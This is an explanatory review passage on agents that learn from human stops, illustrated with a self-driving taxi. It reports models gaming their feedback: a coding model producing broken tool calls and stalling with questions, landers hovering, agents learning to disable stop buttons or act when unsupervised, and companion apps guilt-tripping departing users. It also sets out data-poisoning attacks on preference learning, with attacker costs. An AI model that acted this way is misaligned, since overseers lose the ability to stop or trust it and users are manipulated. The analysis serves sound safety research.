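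The robustness comes from limits on what the agent can learn, as a simple case shows. Suppose a car can follow the vehicle ahead at 10, 20 or 30 metres, and its reward for doing so is *a* + *b* × distance. For any values of *a* and *b*, the reward at 20 metres is halfway between the other two, so it can never be higher than both. An attacker therefore can't teach the car to prefer 20 metres, but neither can honest passengers who want that distance. A more flexible agent could learn what those passengers want, but an attacker could also mislead it in more ways.

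The researchers tried the theory on three simulated control tasks: making a robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum. They first trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear. Where the test predicted that an attack would work, the agent learned the behaviour the attacker intended in 97–100% of cases. Where it predicted that the agent would resist, the attack failed in 88–93% of cases by the same measure.

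The same task could turn out to be attackable after one round of feature training and robust after another, so a company couldn't establish once that driving is robust and then ignore the issue each time it retrains its network. The researchers also caution that the original task may not be robust even if its linear approximation is.

A taxi company has another reason not to take much comfort from robustness. In a robust task, a successful attack requires an amount of interference that grows with the number of runs, but a standing group of hostile riders can supply that. If 5% of riders are always hostile, the number of false stops grows in proportion to the number of trips. The theorem doesn't show that such an attack would succeed, but robustness in this sense doesn't rule it out.

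An attacker who doesn't know how the task works can still estimate it by watching. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that, under extra conditions, this attacker's cost grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of runs to the power ¾. Multiplying the number of runs by 16 raises the bound about eightfold.

#### How many false comparisons it takes

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds false comparisons to a collection of honest ones. This attacker knows everything about the task and can construct whatever pairs of examples the attack requires. For one-step tasks such as answering a question, one of their results says that the number of false comparisons the attacker needs is at most

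(λ‖ω‖² + 2*n*‖ω‖) / 0.28, rounded up.

Here *n* is the number of honest comparisons, ‖ω‖ is the size of the reward weights the attacker wants the system to learn, and λ is the strength of the system's penalty on large weights. If λ and ‖ω‖ are both 1 and there are no honest comparisons, four false ones are enough. With 1,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives just over 7,000 false ones.

This many false comparisons are enough for the attack to succeed, but the attacker may need far fewer. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe the result as showing that an attacker *needs* a number that grows in proportion to the honest comparisons, but the formula doesn't show that. Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum for DPO, but, as they acknowledge, it shrinks as the honest data grow and eventually becomes uninformative. So their work doesn't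 show that a large collection of honest data is safe.

Yang and colleagues' own result comes closer to this. Their attacker can't add anything and can only reverse some of the existing comparisons. In the simplified version of DPO they study, each reversal pushes the trained model by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, so the attacker has to find a set of reversals whose pushes add up to the change they want. Sometimes no such set exists. When one does, the attacker needs at least

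‖*g*‖ / (2β) reversals,

where β is a setting that determines how hard each comparison pushes, and *g* is the combined pull of the honest data and the training penalty against the attacker's goal. The pull of the data is a sum over all the comparisons, so it generally grows with the number of honest comparisons that bear on the same question.

A rider who gives a false verdict on a trip also reverses a label, from "no stop" to "stop" or the reverse. In the street example, raising the stop rate from 2% to 6.9% takes 49 reversals in 1,000 trips and 490 in 10,000. Honest data protect a system when they concern the thing under attack. This also helps explain Hillel and colleagues' results, because few of the ordinary votes in their training set are likely to have concerned an invented animal. Stops are therefore most exposed to attack in situations that honest riders rarely meet, such as a back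 street or an unusual junction.

#### Attackers who watch and adapt

The attackers in those two studies choose their false data once, before training. But companies often retrain their systems, which lets an attacker see what changed and respond. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted this way did significantly more harm than those who could not. The paper models a large population in which each new piece of data has a small fixed chance of coming from an attacker who has seen everything the system has learned so far.

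In the simplest problem they study, the system keeps a running average. If that average tracks the stop rate on the resident's street, and 5% of verdicts come from attackers who always stop, it settles around 6.9% no matter how many trips follow. Attackers who can also see where the taxis go can wait until the taxis start coming back, then stop those first few trips. TermPG would be exposed to this because its optimism sends it back to doubtful places, where the people who want to keep it away could stop it again.

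Bose and colleagues work out upper limits on the damage that any such attacker can do, but only for estimating an average and for sorting data into two classes with a linear rule. They leave more complicated learners to future work, so their guarantees are far from covering an agent that drives a car.

### Cones, children and other physical obstruction

People have obstructed machines in public without using a button. In 2023, protesters immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, and children have obstructed robots in Japanese studies. A protester who puts a cone on a car wants it to stop immediately, and succeeds whether or not the company learns anything from it. This differs from poisoning, but could have the same effect if the company trained on the record of the halt.

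Under the training rule Kendall and colleagues used for their car, any event that ends an episode lowers the value of the actions just before it. If a developer recorded a blocked car as an ordinary takeover, the car could learn to avoid places where protesters gather. The protesters would have changed the service unintentionally, and might never find out. A sidewalk robot like the one Kahn and colleagues trained might learn that a halt is more likely when its camera shows a group of children. It might then keep its distance from them, which could be a good habit but would also let children decide where the robot goes.

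Learning from an adversary can also make a robot better. *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019) notes that people, especially children, have been adversarial and even abusive towards robots, and tries to make use of this behaviour. In its experiments, a robot arm learned to grasp objects while a person applied disturbances to make it fail, which made its grasps more robust. The researchers knew of no earlier work on robots learning from adversarial human users.

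The person pulling objects out of the robot's hand could make the task harder but couldn't change what counted as success. If an object came loose, the grip was too weak. A false stop gives the agent no such information, because the attacker decides whether the trip counts as a failure.

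## What an agent does once it is trained to avoid stops

Even if a company filtered out every mistaken, prejudiced and hostile stop, an agent that learned from the rest could still go wrong, because it could reduce stops without driving better. For example, a taxi could avoid being stopped for bad driving by never leaving the kerb.

### Avoiding stops without doing the task

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa work out how far stops can guide an agent. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's stop rate is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the chance that the person stops that action. Several policies may tie for the lowest rate, and an agent that learns only to avoid stops could end up with any of them.

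How many policies tie depends on what the person objects to. If a supervisor stops the agent every time it departs from the single best action, only the best policy avoids stops. If the supervisor objects to one action in one situation, a great many policies avoid stops, including some that do nothing useful. The researchers call this property of a person's stops their *informativeness*, and they measure it by

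the largest difference in true reward between two policies that both have the lowest possible stop rate.

The agent can't observe the true reward, which is how well a policy does what the person wanted. If the tied policies differ little in true reward, the stops are informative and it hardly matters which policy the agent learns. If they differ a lot, the agent needs some other way to choose between them. The paper proves that no single choice is right for every task.

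The problem appears in Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. A program stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, whose only reward signal is a penalty for each intervention, the craft learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it didn't land. In another test, a simulated runner trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

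The program stopped the lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground, which is dangerous, so every stop was justified. A developer who checked only the stop rate would have concluded that training had worked.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It starts from a *prior policy* that already has some idea of the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. The agent then maximises the expected sum, discounted over time, of

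−(1 if the person stops the agent, otherwise 0) − ω · *D*(new policy, prior policy).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the prior's. It is zero if both give each action the same probability, and it grows if the new policy often takes actions the prior would rarely take. The constant ω sets the weight given to *D*.

Suppose the prior gives descending a 90% probability and hovering 10%. At each step, the divergence from the prior is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for a policy that always hovers and ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1, for one that always descends. With ω at 0.001 and a discount of 0.99 per step, the total penalty is about 0.23 for hovering forever and 0.01 for descending forever. The penalty for an immediate stop is 1, so the agent puts avoiding one ahead of staying close to the prior. But if neither policy leads to stops, the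 agent descends.

With RIFT, the simulated craft learned to land. When the stopping rules covered only the horizontal dimension, it sometimes crashed, because they had never stopped it for hitting the ground too hard. With rules so strict that they would have stopped the expert, the craft approached more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

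The table shows how often the craft landed successfully when the stops were late or wrong.

| Stops during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| False stops, 80% chance per successful-length run | 47% | 92% |
| False stops, 99% chance per successful-length run | 59% | 61% |
| 80% of deserved stops missed at each step | 31% | 99% |
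| 99% of deserved stops missed at each step | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results varied widely between training runs, so small differences within its column mean little. RIFT's advantage is large in most rows but disappears when false stops interrupt almost every run. However, the researchers describe RIFT as still significantly better under extremely high levels of such noise.

Missed stops do less damage than false stops because they only weaken the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99% of deserved stops, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.01 but still applies to the right actions. A false stop also ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have happened next.

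These errors occurred at random, but many human errors recur in the same place. If riders always stop a safe merge, RIFT will learn to avoid merging as long as ω is small, because avoiding stops takes priority over following the prior. RIFT helps when stops leave the task unspecified, but it cannot detect when a consistent stop is mistaken.

Much of the agent's performance also comes from the prior. In the experiments, the prior was trained to imitate an optimal policy, and in the main tests the same optimal policy determined when to stop the agent, so the two sources of guidance agreed unusually well. A prior trained only on interventions succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. A taxi company could start from a policy that can reach a destination, but it may not have one that drives in a way passengers find comfortable.

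None of these tests used human subjects. Pronovost and colleagues explain that it is hard to control precisely how people intervene, and that simulation suits a test of their theory better. Simulation is a reasonable choice for that purpose, but the tests don't show how RIFT would perform with a real supervisor.

### Losing the future when a run ends

How the software records a stop can matter as much as the penalty for it. If the software records a *termination*, the training rule assigns zero value to everything after the stop. This is why a takeover cut an action's value from 10 to 1 in the earlier example of Kendall and colleagues' car.

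With *truncation*, the run still ends at the stop, but the training rule adds the estimated value of the situation that the agent would have faced next. In the same example, an action before a takeover would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10, the same as any other action. The car would learn nothing from the takeover unless the developer added a penalty. A penalty of 1 would lower the value to 9, and the developer could change the size of the penalty to control how strongly each takeover affects the policy.

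Pronovost and colleagues tested how much termination can distort learning. They trained a lander from a prior policy, recording each stop as a termination with no penalty. The policy should have stayed close to the prior, but it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the run was enough to teach avoidance, because the agent lost any reward it could have collected afterwards. RIFT therefore records stops as truncations instead.

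With truncation, if the person always stops the agent at the same point, the agent never acts in the situation that would have followed, so its estimate of that situation's value is partly a guess. Truncation can also be the wrong choice when a stop ends something valuable. A taxi company loses the rest of the fare when a passenger ends the trip, and TermPG's survival discount accounts for that loss. But the lost fare is a poor measure of the passenger's discomfort, because it makes the same objection count for more at the start of a long trip than near the end.

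### A coding model that escaped bad marks

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives a rare account of similar behaviour in a commercial product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. It turns these responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

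Cursor's Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid, so a broken call never received a negative reward. A failed attempt at the task did receive one, which made similar attempts less likely. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer therefore gradually learned to produce broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

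Part of the reward depended on the changes Composer made to the user's code, so it also learned to put off risky changes by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward function gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. The company says editing rates would have fallen steeply if it had not intervened. It noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

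Composer's questions resemble the lander's hovering because both agents could avoid a penalty by not attempting the part of the task that might lead to one. The broken tool calls suggest that discarding data can also be dangerous. If a driving system discards takeovers with no visible cause, its agent could learn to misbehave in ways the filter doesn't detect. This is only an inference from the Cursor case, but it gives developers a reason to check the data they discard as well as the data they keep.

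Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users provide the feedback, because users who are trying to get something done are less forgiving than a benchmark. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward may not capture what users want. They report that they found the excess of clarifying questions through monitoring, and they don't mention complaints from users.

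This account comes from the company itself, which reports modest improvements in a comparison with users, with 2.28% more edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company doesn't say how often Composer produced broken calls or whether a user who interrupts an edit affects the reward, and it doesn't publish the full reward function. The account is therefore good evidence that a model trained on users' reactions can learn to dodge them, but only indirect evidence about stop buttons.

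### Agents that ignore interruptions

Hovering and asking questions both leave the person free to intervene, but an agent could also reduce stops by making itself harder to stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to design an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) defines an agent as safely interruptible if the policy it eventually learns has the same expected value whether or not people interrupt it during training. The agent obeys interruptions when they happen, but it learns to do the task as if nobody will interrupt.

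Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, can satisfy this because it values an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the *best* action available next, even if the agent ends up doing something else. A related method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be the one an interruption imposed.

Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a door where an operator sends it back half the time. Going through the door is worth 10, turning back is worth 2, and the robot multiplies the value of the next step by 0.9. Q-learning values the approach to the door at 0.9 × 10, or 9. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 5.4. If a detour that avoids the operator is worth 7, the robot takes the detour under Sarsa but keeps using the door under Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning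 that it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, and that a modified Sarsa can be too.

The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if an operator always turns it back at the door. The theory therefore lets the agent ignore some interruptions early on and obey them more reliably over time. In one schedule from El Mhamdi and colleagues, the chance of obeying at step *t* is 1 − *c*/log(*t*). With *c* equal to 1 and natural logarithms, an agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. The researchers designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt constantly, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, few passengers would accept a car that sometimes ignores its stop button in order to learn.

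#### The gridworld test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The agent had to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it lost a point at every step. One square of the corridor had a 50% chance of holding the agent until the run ended after 100 steps. The agent could disable this interruption by first stepping on a button, which made its route longer.

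A2C, which learns the value of its own behaviour with the interruptions included, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, didn't. But this result required a small change to Rainbow. When an interruption replaced its move to the left with a move up, Rainbow had to record the move up. If it had recorded the move it had chosen, it would have learned that moving left often fails.

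Another test in the paper is closer to the situation of an inattentive passenger. A shortcut carried a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half the runs, and the agent could see whether the supervisor was there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, so Rainbow's safe interruptibility didn't give it a general tendency to respect supervision.

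The tests used tiny artificial worlds, and the results exclude the worst quarter of training runs to reduce variation. The tests are useful mainly because they show that two ordinary algorithms, with no special instructions about the button, can treat it differently.

#### Two cars and a frightened passenger

A car can influence a passenger's willingness to intervene without touching the controls. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two hypothetical self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both get a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision.

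Bob's car can therefore get more reward by following too closely, because the penalty is smaller than what it gains when Adam doesn't brake. Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even if he sees snow ahead. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob's car learns from what Adam does to his own car. The researchers prove that removing the interrupted experiences from the data can restore safe interruptibility if the cars can detect interruptions.

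#### The conflict with learning from stops

An agent can learn from stops only if they change its policy, but safe interruptibility requires that interruptions leave the learned policy unchanged. A developer who removes every interrupted experience from training keeps the agent from learning to resist stops, but also keeps it from learning what the passenger objected to.

Truncation doesn't remove this conflict. It prevents the agent from treating the lost future as a penalty, but RIFT still subtracts 1 for each stop, so the agent still has a reason to prevent stops. The developer can't weaken this reason without also weakening the lesson.

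A better compromise might be to penalise the action that people dislike, whether or not anybody presses the button. The version of TermPG that subtracts the estimated hidden cost from the reward does something like this. If merging has an estimated cost of 2, merging lowers the agent's reward by 2 even when the button is disabled. But this version also keeps the survival discount, which gives the agent a separate reason to avoid being stopped. And if the agent disabled the button, later data would contain no stops, so the estimated cost of merging would gradually fall.

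### When avoiding stops and earning reward agree

Tennenholtz and colleagues see less of a conflict, since they regard avoiding termination and maximising reward as "aligned". They also write that termination and reward "may not align". These statements are compatible because a person may stop the agent for something the reward doesn't penalise, such as hitting a coin, but the agent still loses future reward when it is stopped.

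The argument that longer survival brings more reward depends on the model's assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and a stopped agent gets 0 from then on. Under this assumption, continuing can never be worse than stopping, but it can be if rewards can be negative. Suppose a delivery robot loses 0.1 per step and gets 5 for a delivery that is 60 steps away. Completing the delivery gives it 5 − 6, or −1, while being stopped now gives it 0, so it would do better to provoke someone into stopping it.

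Even with positive rewards, the agent values survival less as a trip nears its end. In the earlier coin example, where each step earns 1, hitting the first coin lowers the expected reward by about 35 in an endless game, but by only about 0.27 if five steps remain. An agent that could gain 0.5 by cutting a corner and hitting a coin would avoid doing so early in the trip but do it just before arriving, even though the passenger would dislike it equally in both cases.

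An agent trained to avoid stops also has a reason to disable the stop button. Even if the agent in this example never hits a coin, the passenger still has a 1.8% chance of stopping it at each step. Over a trip of 100 steps, it would collect about 47 of the 100 available points on average. If it could disable the button, it would collect all 100. Driving better can't close that gap, because these stops don't depend on how the agent drives.

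The claim holds up fairly well within the model, where the agent cannot disable the button, distract the passenger or make them afraid to press it. If a real agent could take such actions, the same incentive would encourage it to take them.

### Learning that the agent can't steer

An agent that learns what people want while acting on it can sometimes influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and accepts the first answer. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier career and the larger reward by asking the mother. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable*, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn.

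If both parents would give the same answer, it makes no difference which one the child asks. The answer is already a fact about the world, and asking only reveals it. The researchers call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*. Formally, the learner's belief in a reward function *R* after a history *h* has to take the form

P(*R* | *h*) = sum over all possible worlds *w* of P(*R* | *w*) · P(*w* | *h*).

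The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, through the last term, but they can't change which reward function is right in that world.

An agent may still manipulate the process even if it can't shift the result *on average*. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a White victory, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

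The TerMDP treats hidden costs as fixed facts about a person, so the model appears uninfluenceable. A real system may still be influenceable, depending on what the model leaves out. Suppose a passenger with a tolerance of 4 dislikes merges by 2 units. They have an 11.9% chance of pressing the stop button after a merge if they are watching the road, but only a 1.8% chance if they are looking at their phone and don't notice the merge. If the car can tell when the passenger is looking down, training will favour merging at those moments because fewer trips end in a stop.

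The system would then record many merges with few stops and infer that this passenger doesn't mind merging. The car need not intend to deceive anyone, because ordinary training favours any behaviour that leads to fewer stopped trips. Its timing resembles the child's choice of which parent to ask, and the agents in the test with the absent supervisor learned similar timing.

A model that included the passenger's attention would treat the absence of a stop during phone use as almost no evidence. The car could still choose when to merge, but merging while the passenger was on the phone would no longer lower the estimated penalty. The model would also have to account for every other way the car can affect use of the button, such as frightening the passenger or tiring them out. Armstrong and colleagues also present a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable, based on what the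 agent would have learned under different behaviour. Both approaches require the developer to know what people's feedback means, which can't be learned from a record of stops alone.

### Uncertainty as a reason to accept a stop

Another approach tries to give the agent a reason to let people stop it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines a well-known argument for this, the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, a robot aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain about them. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide.

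In one example, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking immediately has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or 18. Because Rob learns about the booking's value to Alice from her refusal, it has no reason to prevent her from refusing.

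If Alice always answers according to her real preferences, this reasoning holds however confident Rob is, as long as some doubt remains. Neth objects that people's signals can mislead. Rob might mishear, or Alice might misrepresent what she wants, even to herself. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

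while booking without asking is worth 40. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are wrong, Rob does better not to ask.

Applying the same formula to other ranges shows how strongly the result depends on Rob's confidence.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Chance that Alice wants it | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if she is never wrong | Error rate above which Rob doesn't ask |
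|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

An agent that learns from feedback usually becomes more confident as it gathers data, so this reason to defer gets weaker. The agent also learns how often people press stop because they are in a hurry, afraid of a neighbourhood or curious about the button. If it correctly learns to discount those stops, it has less reason to obey the next one.

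Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably wrong, if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers would then have to specify the right initial beliefs about what people want. That is presumably just as hard as specifying exactly what people want, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary.

Neth's other objection is that an agent might not value learning at all. The argument that it would relies on the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real system could only approximate it.

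This objection is less pressing for existing systems. Neth acknowledges that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game, so he is challenging a proof rather than predicting how a particular product will behave. Misleading signals are a more practical concern because people produce so many of them, but they matter here only if the agent can refuse the stop. If a taxi's stop button overrides the software, the passenger can still get out even when the software calculates that stopping is a mistake.

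### Companion apps and the goodbye

Users of companion chatbots often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps for replies that put emotional pressure on the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The first version of the paper found such replies in 43% of farewells, and a later version gives 37%.

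In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, similar manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Some replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app altogether.

This is a problem for any system that treats a longer conversation as a sign of satisfaction. In the TerMDP, each message that a user sends without leaving counts as evidence that the hidden cost is low. If a user stays to argue with a chatbot that guilt-trips them, the guilt-tripping would therefore look harmless. An app that trained on exits and measured success by conversation length could learn to guilt-trip users more, even if they later left for good.

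The study does not show that the apps learned this behaviour from exits. The researchers examined the replies and their effects on people, but had no record of how the companies trained their models. A company could have written instructions that encouraged this behaviour, or trained the model to maximise engagement in some other way. A model could also have learned it from fiction and online conversations in which people beg each other to stay.

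## Safeguards for systems used by the public

A company that trains on stops can guard against these failures at several points, from when a passenger reaches for the stop button to the weeks after it releases a new model. Tennenholtz and colleagues advise caution in real-world applications but don't specify precautions. Much of the evidence on safeguards comes from related problems, such as learning from ratings or combining models trained on many people's data, so it is only a rough guide to how the safeguards would work in a taxi.

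### When the person stops the agent

The easiest safeguard is to ask users why they stopped the system. A self-driving taxi could have one button for ending the trip and another for reporting a problem with the driving, and the company could train only on the second. This helps with stops caused by something other than the driving. A similar choice in a chatbot would help its developer identify users who leave because their question has been answered.

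Asking drivers why they took over helps even when some of the answers are careless. Suppose the driver whose enjoyment of mountain roads gave those roads a false cost of 2 makes all other takeovers because of discomfort. The car now asks for a reason after each takeover, and a third of the answers are random taps on one of four options. If the system trains only on the takeovers marked "discomfort", the false cost falls to about 0.5.

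Asking people why they stopped the system can't correct a false belief. A passenger who wrongly thinks the brakes are weak will sincerely report that the car was unsafe. Few people will admit to prejudice, and an attacker can pick whichever reason does the most damage.

To correct people's false beliefs about an agent, a company has to reach them before they judge it. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, propose showing people a few clips of the agent's behaviour, chosen to help them predict the rest. To score a set of clips, they train a classifier on those clips alone and measure how well it predicts the agent's actions in situations the classifier hasn't seen. A search program tries many sets and keeps the highest-scoring one.

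In a study of 160 people, participants watched five episodes of a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but only accelerated or only slowed down in the leftmost lane. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring set of episodes were better at picking the scene in which the car was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

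The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is modest. The study compared good sets of clips with bad ones, so it doesn't show that seeing clips is better than seeing none. Its agent also never changed, whereas an agent that learns from stops would change, and clips of it would go out of date.

A pilot study also found that people focused on collisions. If the clips they watched contained one, they tended to match them with other scenes that did, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. A company might therefore cause unnecessary stops if it honestly included a rare crash, or discourage necessary ones if it left the crash out. Safety drivers could watch such clips during training, but few taxi passengers would watch five of them before a ride.

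#### Teaching people to answer the way the system expects

Another approach is to get people to respond in the way the learning method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people learn the scoring of a delivery game and then compare pairs of short routes in it. Some learning methods assume that people prefer the route that has collected more points, while others assume that they prefer the one with fewer bad decisions, even if it has collected fewer points so far.

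The wording of the question made a small difference. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's answers significantly towards the points rule. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. Training people to apply either rule worked better, but training in the decision rule did not carry over to a second game. The researchers suspect that people got tired from learning the rule and then a new game.

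These experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and some of the effects were unintended. In a version of the game that involved chance, one question was meant to make people consider how good a position each route ended in. It had no significant effect on that, but it significantly moved their answers towards the decision rule. People trained in the points rule followed it closely, yet the system learned worse rewards from their answers than from untrained people's answers. Getting people to fit the model therefore doesn't guarantee that the system learns what they want.

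Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. A company could use the same tools to report fewer complaints without improving its service. For example, if a taxi's screen asked "Was the car unsafe?", passengers who were merely uncomfortable would answer no. To detect this, the company could show different wordings to randomly chosen passengers and publish the total number of stops, regardless of the reasons people gave.

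Explaining what the button does can also affect when people press it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who thought their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. A passenger who knows that stops train the car may start pressing the button to influence how it drives in future.

### When the agent learns from the stop

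When a patient and an impatient rider dislike a manoeuvre equally, a system that estimates each rider's tolerance separately infers the same level of dislike for both, even though the impatient rider stops it more often. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by comparing each answer's reward with the rewards typical of its preference group.

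Also estimating each rider's preferences separately gives more protection. If a rider fears a district, taxis would then learn to avoid it only on that rider's trips, and 50 hostile riders could keep taxis off a street only on their own trips. However, most riders take too few trips for the system to learn their individual preferences.

A common compromise is to start from the average of all riders and move towards the individual's record as it grows. For example, the company could give each new rider an imaginary history of 100 trips with two stops. After two real stops in ten trips, the rider's estimated stop rate is (2 + 2) / (100 + 10), or 3.6%, rather than the 20% in the rider's own record. After 40 stops in 200 trips, which is still 20%, the estimate is 14%.

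Training a separate model for each customer requires the company to keep a detailed record of what frightens and annoys that person. Separate models also can't cover everything a self-driving car does, because some of its behaviour, such as how much room it leaves for a cyclist, affects people who aren't customers. That behaviour needs fixed limits that no number of stop signals can change.

#### Acting on uncertain costs

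TermPG keeps three estimates of each cost and uses the lowest. A company could instead choose the estimate according to who is in the car. If the estimates for a manoeuvre were 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, a test car carrying paid staff could use 0.2 and try it, while a taxi carrying a passenger could use 1.1 and avoid it.

Paid staff may not object to the same things as the public. Caution also slows learning, and even using the average of the three estimates can reduce performance. When Tennenholtz and colleagues used the average in their simplified Atari games, the score fell from 9.7 to 5.2 in Space Invaders and from 1.4 to 0.7 in Seaquest.

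An uncertain agent can also ask before it acts. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) designed an agent that pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and offers a human trainer two actions. The trainer can reject either or both. The agent always asks the first time. In the standard setting, its chance of asking then halves with each question it has asked in similar surroundings. In a more cautious setting, the chance falls by only 1% each time, so after 100 questions there is still a 37% chance of another. The trainer also reviews recorded clips later, without time pressure.

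This would spare passengers some of the unpleasant surprises that TermPG needs in order to learn. However, Frye and Feige tested it only in small grid worlds, where the trainer was a program that never made a mistake. A passenger who has to approve every unusual merge might start approving them out of habit, as Anthropic suspects some users of its coding agent do.

#### Limiting accounts and unusual data

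A company can reduce the damage from poisoning by limiting how much each account can contribute. If one resident made all 50 hostile trips in the earlier street example, counting only three of them would reduce the false cost from 1.3 to about 0.15. But the limit does nothing against 50 people who each stop one trip, or against one person with 50 accounts. It also reduces the influence of a wheelchair user who meets the same obstacle every day.

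Robust estimators limit the influence of unusual data, whoever it comes from. A simple one is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) tests it in federated learning, where many participants train a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server.

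The paper scores the model from 0 to 1 on how well it finds cases of a rare class, counting both missed cases and false alarms. Ordinary averaging scored 0.722 without an attack and 0.030 under attack. The robust method scored 0.393 under attack, recovering about half of the loss. When the researchers also added random noise to protect participants' privacy, the score fell to 0.119.

Trimming is less suitable for stops, because each verdict is either yes or no and very few are yes. On a street where 20 of 1,000 riders honestly stop the taxi, discarding the highest 5% of verdicts removes all 20 stops. The system would then be trained as if no rider had objected there.

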